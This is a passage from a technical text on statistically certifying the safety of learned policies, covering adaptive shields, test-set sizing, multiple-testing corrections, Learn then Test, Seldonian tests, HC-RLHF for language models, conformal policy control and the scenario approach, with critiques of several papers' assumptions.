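Without a reliable simulator, a filter can learn to predict the next state and keep a margin for its own errors. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robots whose friction, mass and gravity change between episodes. Its shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to danger. Conformal prediction, the technique that adjusted β after violations, sets the margin from recent prediction errors so that only about 2% of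 errors exceed it. If no action passes, the shield takes the one with the best score.

The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the 2% and ε̄ is, in effect, the share of steps on which the shield finds no safe action. If it always finds one, an episode of 1,000 steps may still contain 20 unsafe steps on average. If it fails to find one on 5% of steps, the bound rises to 69. The theorem says only that ε̄ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound is vacuous. The result also limits an average, so it permits rare catastrophes in the same way as a cost limit.

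Kwon and colleagues tested the shield together with a training objective that discourages risky actions, on two robots and four tasks with three random seeds each. The combination had consistently lower violation rates than six other methods and competitive returns, even though those methods received the true friction and mass, which the shield had to infer. It continued to perform well when these parameters moved outside the training range. The extra computation lengthened episodes by 5% to 45%.

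The shield's distance threshold can still break safety. To save time, the shield skips its check whenever the robot is farther than this threshold from danger, and Kwon and colleagues set the threshold to 0.275. Skipping the check is safe only if the robot cannot cover that distance in one step, and a lighter robot on a slippery floor may move farther than expected. A user can test this by recording the robot's largest single-step movement under the most extreme conditions.

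Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users trust the probabilities outside the conditions in which the data were collected, and recommend using the shield as one layer among several. They also recommend reporting how often the shield intervenes, which was on 7% to 29% of steps in their experiments. How often no action passed is more useful for the theorem, because it is the only way to estimate ε̄.

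## Tuning on one data set and testing safety on another

Shields, filters and slope limits keep tuned hyperparameters out of the safety mechanism, but many systems have no such safeguards. An engineer can still measure how safe the finished policy is, as long as the test data was not used for tuning. This test works for any policy, whatever values of N∧, β or the step size produced it.

### From the requirement to the verdict

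The requirement has to be set first. It consists of a quantity, a limit on that quantity, and a failure probability δ. The choice of quantity affects which setting is certified. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) tuned a learned scheduler that shares radio capacity among phone users. When they required an average packet delay of at most 10 milliseconds, the certified setting met that limit, but more than a tenth of its packets took longer than 10 milliseconds. When they instead required 90% of packets to arrive within 10 milliseconds, the certified setting had far fewer long delays, and its average delay also happened to be lower.

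The next choice is where to tune.

| Where to tune | What the engineer can measure | What the tuning puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Any policy, as often as needed, crashes included | Nothing physical, but a long search tends to find settings that profit from the simulator's errors |
| Recorded data | Policies that resemble the one that collected the data | Nothing physical, but every record used for tuning is lost to the test |
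| Live system | The real failure rate | People and equipment, with every bad candidate |

The guarantee holds whether the engineer tunes the hyperparameters by grid search, with an optimiser or by guessing, because only the chosen policy goes on to the safety test. The test runs once, on data that nobody has used. If the policy passes, it goes into service; otherwise the result is "no solution found" and the baseline stays in place. The procedure must be allowed to return this result, because when every candidate is unsafe, a procedure that always returns a new policy will always return an unsafe one, whatever δ the user chose.

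The engineer should calculate the size of the test set from the safety requirement, set those data aside, and tune on the rest. All the data from a given run or patient should go in the same set, because transitions from the same run resemble each other. Dropping outliers, choosing a kernel or picking a metric while looking at the test data counts as tuning on them.

### Why the same data cannot do both jobs

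Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings, and each produces a policy that fails in 2% of its runs, twice the permitted 1%. Any one policy has a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 94%. The engineer will naturally pick that policy, which has a clean record only because so many were tested.

A formal test for each candidate does not remove the problem. If 20 unsafe candidates each face a test with a 5% error rate on independent data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Farzaneh and Simeone give 39.5% for 50 tests at 1%. When all candidates share one test set, their results are correlated. The chance of a false pass may then be well below 64% or above it, and the engineer rarely knows which.

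The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides δ by the number of candidates, as the union bound allows. With 20 candidates, each is tested at 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the number of failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% from 299 to 597. If each candidate needs its own runs, the total is 11,940. An engineer who uses the tuning data to pick a single candidate needs only 299 runs to test it.

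Bonferroni's correction ignores the correlation between the candidates' results, which a bootstrap can estimate from the data. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a bootstrap in this way to choose N, the number of answers a language model system draws before keeping the one with the highest score. The rule computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over N = 1, valid for all candidate values of N at once, and picks a larger N only if the bound is positive. The guarantee that the chosen N does no worse than N = 1 is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

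An engineer is most tempted to reuse data after a failed test, when raising N∧ from 10 to 20 for a second attempt. That attempt needs fresh data, because the first result influenced the new choice. Fresh data alone are not enough, because the 64% figure already assumed them for every candidate, so the attempts must also share δ. An engineer who does not know how many attempts there will be can run the first at δ/2, the second at δ/4 and so on, since these add up to at most δ. To show a failure rate below 1% with δ = 0.05, the first attempt then needs 368 runs without a failure, the second 437, and each later one about 69 more than the one before.

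### How many runs a test needs

If a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1−p)^n. At p = 1%, this falls below 5% when n reaches 299, so a policy that fails in 1% of runs or more has at most a 5% chance of completing 299 test runs without a failure. An engineer can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but the test then needs more runs to keep the same 5% limit.

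| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs with no failure | Runs with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The longer test, which allows one failure, can be worth running because a policy with a tenth of the allowed failure probability passes it 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the test that allows none. The same test sizes apply to the failure probability of a learning algorithm, but they then count whole data sets.

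The number of clean runs needed to rule out a 1% failure rate depends heavily on the inequality used in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, requires 14,979. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses a combined bound, Hoeffding–Bentkus, which is equally rigorous but requires only 299 because it gives exactly (1−p)^n when there are no failures.

All these sizes assume that the engineer fixes the number of runs in advance. Continuing until the results look good is another kind of selection. Farzaneh and Simeone describe tests that let the engineer decide when to stop as results come in, based on a running score. For a limit of 1%, one such score starts at 1, goes up by 0.505% after each safe run, and halves after each failure. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the expected score never rises, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20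 is at most 5%. The engineer can therefore check the score after every run and certify the policy as soon as the score reaches 20. That takes 595 safe runs if there are no failures, and about 138 more safe runs for each failure.

### Certifying several settings at once

Learn then Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, certifies a whole list of settings. The user first fixes the candidates, the limit α on the average loss, and δ. For each candidate, the method tests the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. With losses between 0 and 1 and n test examples, the Hoeffding version computes

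p = exp(−2n(α − measured risk)²),

or 1 if the measured risk is above α. Candidates with p at or below δ divided by the number of candidates go into the certified set. With probability at least 1−δ, every setting in that set meets the limit. The user can then choose among them by any criterion, including their performance on the same data. If the set is empty, the method returns nothing.

Farzaneh and Simeone report one run of this procedure on a program that sorts images of clothing into ten categories. The run used 12 candidate settings and 10,000 test images, with α = 20% and δ = 0.2. A setting passed if its measured error was at most 18.6%. Four settings passed with errors of about 16%, and the other eight failed with errors of about 20.1% or more.

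Bonferroni's correction wastes data when the user already knows which settings are likely to be safer. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend fixed-sequence testing in that case. With SPIBB, the user might train policies with thresholds of 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10, and test them in that order, each at the full δ, stopping at the first that fails. No correction is necessary, because the procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The user must choose the order without looking at the test data. If the order turns out to be wrong, the guarantee still holds, and the only effect is that the test stops early.

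*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) extends Learn then Test to systems that must meet several limits. According to Farzaneh and Simeone, the method keeps only the settings that no other setting beats on every objective, then tests them in a fixed sequence.

In published comparisons, ordinary tuning, which takes the setting with the lowest measured risk, broke the risk limit far more often than Learn then Test. Over 100 random splits of the clothing data, Farzaneh and Simeone found that ordinary tuning broke the 20% limit in 53% of runs and Learn then Test in 3%, while δ allowed this in up to 20% of runs. For the radio scheduler, with 256 settings, ordinary tuning broke the limit in 66% of runs and Learn then Test in none.

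For the clothing result, Farzaneh and Simeone chose the certified setting with the lowest measured error. The setting with the lowest measured error overall always has the lowest p-value, so whenever Learn then Test returned a setting, it was the same one ordinary tuning chose. On the same splits, the difference between 53% and 3% can therefore come only from runs in which Learn then Test returned nothing, and these must be at least half of all runs. That is hard to reconcile with the printed run, in which four settings passed easily. Still, the result shows how much of the method's safety can come from being allowed to return nothing.

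### Testing a policy on recorded data

A safety test on recorded data has to estimate a new policy's return from runs collected under a different policy, the baseline. High-confidence policy improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does this with importance sampling, which weights each recorded return by the probability of the run's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the baseline.

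Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the baseline takes 25% of the time. A recorded run of ten steps then has a weight of 4^10, or about a million, if all ten actions match, and zero otherwise, so only about one run in a million contributes. If the new policy instead follows the baseline 90% of the time and takes that action otherwise, the largest weight is 1.3^10, or about 14. The method therefore tests mixtures of the learned policy and the baseline, which Laroche and colleagues varied in steps of 10%. Returning the mixture with the highest lower bound adds another selection step, so each bound should hold at δ/10 or be corrected in some other way.

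The lower bound can be exact or approximate. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm "safe" if its bound is exact and "semi-safe" if its bound is approximate, which Thomas and colleagues would call "quasi-Seldonian". Student's t-test gives an approximate bound because it assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. The bootstrap also gives an approximate bound, by resampling the recorded runs with replacement and using the spread of the estimates across the resampled data sets. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with learned models of the environment, and its bound is approximate too.

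The t-test is approximate, but it needs much less data than an exact bound. If episode costs range from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the measured average is 20 against a limit of 25, then at δ = 0.05 Hoeffding's inequality needs 600 episodes to certify the policy and the t-test needs 46. Satija and colleagues tried an exact bound and found the resulting policies very conservative, so they used the t-test in all their experiments. They admit that the test's assumption is technically false but consider it reasonable for averages.

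The t-test's normality assumption is least reasonable when disasters are rare. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its average cost is 1, above a limit of 0.5. A test of 46 episodes contains no disaster 63% of the time. The measured average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test adds no margin and passes the policy. Its real error rate is at least 63%, against a nominal 5%. The bootstrap has the same weakness, because resampling 46 harmless episodes can't produce a harmful one.

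### The Seldonian framework

The Seldonian framework (Thomas et al., 2019) turned this kind of test into a general design for learning algorithms. The algorithm chooses a candidate using one part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on g, the user's measure of undesirable behaviour. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise returns "no solution found". The proof relies only on the confidence bound, so the candidate search can use any method and any tuned hyperparameters.

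An earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), tests several candidates at once against a baseline whose performance it must also estimate. With l candidates, it computes each bound at δ/(l+1) to cover the l candidates and the baseline. The bounds come from t-tests, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

A candidate search that only maximises estimated return tends to produce policies that fail the safety test, because it favours policies whose returns are overestimated by chance. Practical versions therefore also predict whether a candidate will pass. The 2020 restatement of high-confidence policy improvement uses the tuning data to predict the lower bound that a test set of a given size would produce. Poor predictions lead to failed tests or an unnecessarily cautious policy, but they do not reduce safety.

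### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers that score well under a reward model, a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, fits a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold τ, using a Lagrangian multiplier to balance the two.

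In the main threshold experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. In the test, the cost model scores the candidate's answers, and a t-test at δ = 0.1 gives an upper bound on their average cost. With 4,000 samples, the bound is only about 0.02 standard deviations above the measured average. Training uses a much wider margin, which depends on two coefficients that the researchers tuned. With their values of 4 and 2 and 128 answers per batch, the average cost must be about half a standard deviation below the threshold. A bad choice of coefficients would make the model less helpful or more likely to fail the test, but it would not weaken the guarantee.

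To check the failure rate, they ran 30 trials with their smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and resampled training sets of 1,000. None returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent trials without a failure would be just enough to support a rate under 10%, but these trials were not independent because they drew on the same pool of data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials are evidence that the cautious training works, but they don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

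The threshold experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a cost constraint but no safety test. Both returned safe models at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran one trial per threshold, which they say is too few to establish a failure rate.

HC-RLHF's answers were also at least as good as Safe RLHF's. Another language model judged answers to 100 unseen prompts from two 3-billion-parameter models, one trained with each method. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, and HC-RLHF's more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with ties on the rest. If the two models were equally harmless, a lead as large as the one on harmlessness would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

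The guarantee covers the average score from the learned cost model, which is only an indirect measure of harm to people. Chittepu and colleagues train that model only on comparisons between answers. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF omits them. Before relying on a threshold, a user should read some of the answers that score near it.

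The printed algorithm also compares the upper bound with 0 instead of τ. At τ = −12, code that follows it literally would pass any model whose average cost is clearly below 0. Subtracting τ from each score before the test corrects this.

### Limiting how far a policy may move

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to set how far an optimised policy may depart from it, whereas the tests so far check whether a finished policy is safe. The user needs a safe policy with an expected loss of at most α and the data it produced. The method sets its limit before the new policy acts, unlike the online conformal rule for β, which adjusts after violations.

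The limit c caps the ratio of each action's optimised probability to its safe probability. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the confidence multiplier.) Each action gets the smaller of its optimised probability and c times its safe probability, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy has probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the optimised one has 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8. With c = 4, the result is the optimised policy. With c = 1, the last action gets probability 0.5, and with c = 0.1, the result is the safe policy.

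The algorithm starts with a small cap and raises it step by step. At each step, it estimates the capped policy's loss by importance sampling, and adds an allowance for the next outcome being as bad as possible. It stops before this estimate exceeds α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record in the data is replaced. If α = 0.2, B = 1 and replacing one record changes the cap by 5% on average, the bound is 0.24. The exact weights in the theorem take too long to compute, so the working algorithm approximates them.

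This result has no δ because the expectation averages over both the calibration data and future situations. With α = 0.05 and ε near zero, one team in ten could get a policy that fails half the time, if the other nine teams' policies never fail. Learn then Test with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 guarantees that at least nine teams in ten get a policy within the 5% limit, but it doesn't limit how often the tenth team's policy fails.

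A method can be less cautious if its guarantee only has to hold on average. Prinster and colleagues compared a related method with this kind of guarantee to Learn then Test for filtering false claims out of answers to medical questions. Both methods kept the share of false claims under the target, but the related method retained more true claims.

In the policy experiments, the cap held violations at the 20% target while a program chose which data to learn from. In a synthetic test modelled on biomolecule design, over 80% of the proposed sequences were infeasible without a cap. Caps above 60% slightly improved the final result, presumably because fewer proposals were wasted, but caps that high do more to reduce waste than to prevent harm.

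### Fitting a safe region and bounding violations together

The scenario approach, a method from control theory, lets the same runs serve for fitting and testing, and charges for it in the bound. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, run a trained policy many times and fit a boundary around the states from which it stays safe. If N runs include k violations and the boundary has d parameters, the chance of a violation is at most ε, with confidence 1−δ, provided that

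C(k+d−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, and the sum runs from i = 0 to k+d−1. A more flexible boundary has more parameters and so gives a larger ε, in the same way that more candidates make Bonferroni's correction stricter. With d = 1 and no violations, the condition reduces to (1−ε)^N ≤ δ, which is the rule behind the 299 runs.

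Prashant and Easwaran compute their bounds from a shorter formula that they derive from this theorem. With d = 1 and no violations, the shorter formula gives ε = 0 for any number of runs, while the theorem gives 0.69% for 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001. Anyone who needs the guarantee should solve the full inequality numerically.

With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the estimated violation rate of a simulated four-legged robot was between 11% and 41%. Further training from starting states that tended to lead into the uncertain region between a strict and a lenient boundary narrowed the range to 9–18%. Ordinary further training left it at 20–45%. For balancing a pole on a cart, the range narrowed from 21–48% to 10–15%. Because these figures come from the short formula, the true upper limits may be higher. The printed upper limits already allow about one violation in every six or seven runs.

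### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Quantity within the limit | Strength of the guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 runs without a failure | Failure rate per run, under 1% | A worse policy passes at most 5% of the time | Independent runs, one candidate |
| Learn then Test | Average loss of every certified setting | Probability at least 1−δ over the test data | Bounded loss, candidates or their order fixed in advance |
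| Seldonian test with an exact bound | Average of the user's measure g | Probability at least 1−δ over the data | Unused test data, known range of values |
| HC-RLHF | Average score from the cost model | About 1−δ | Roughly normal average, same kind of prompts in use |
| Conformal policy control | Expected loss, up to α plus a stability term | An average over data sets, with no δ | A safe starting policy, exact weights |
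| Scenario approach | Chance that a new run violates the constraint | Probability at least 1−δ over the sampled runs | Safe starting states, runs in use like those sampled |

All six depend on the test resembling the policy's later use. Suppose a delivery robot completes 299 test runs in dry weather without a failure. If 10% of its later runs are in rain and it fails half of those, its overall failure rate is 5%, five times the certified limit of 1%. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, which changes the prompts after the test. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating when conditions shift. A robot that will work in rain needs a separate full-size test in rain, because 299 runs in mixed weather might include only a few wet ones.

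To support a claim of fewer than one catastrophic failure per million runs, a test needs about three million runs without such a failure, which would take nearly six years at one run a minute. Simulated runs are much faster, but they are evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces these rare failures.

A test on the live system can cause the accidents it is meant to rule out. A policy that fails in 5% of runs takes 20 runs on average to fail. If the engineer stops at the first failure, each rejected candidate causes one accident. Testing candidates in order from the most cautious setting, and stopping at the first that fails, limits the total to one accident. Where even one accident is unacceptable, live runs cannot establish the failure rate, and the evidence has to come from a simulator or from a design such as LoSBO, which relies on limits that an engineer can argue for in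 advance.
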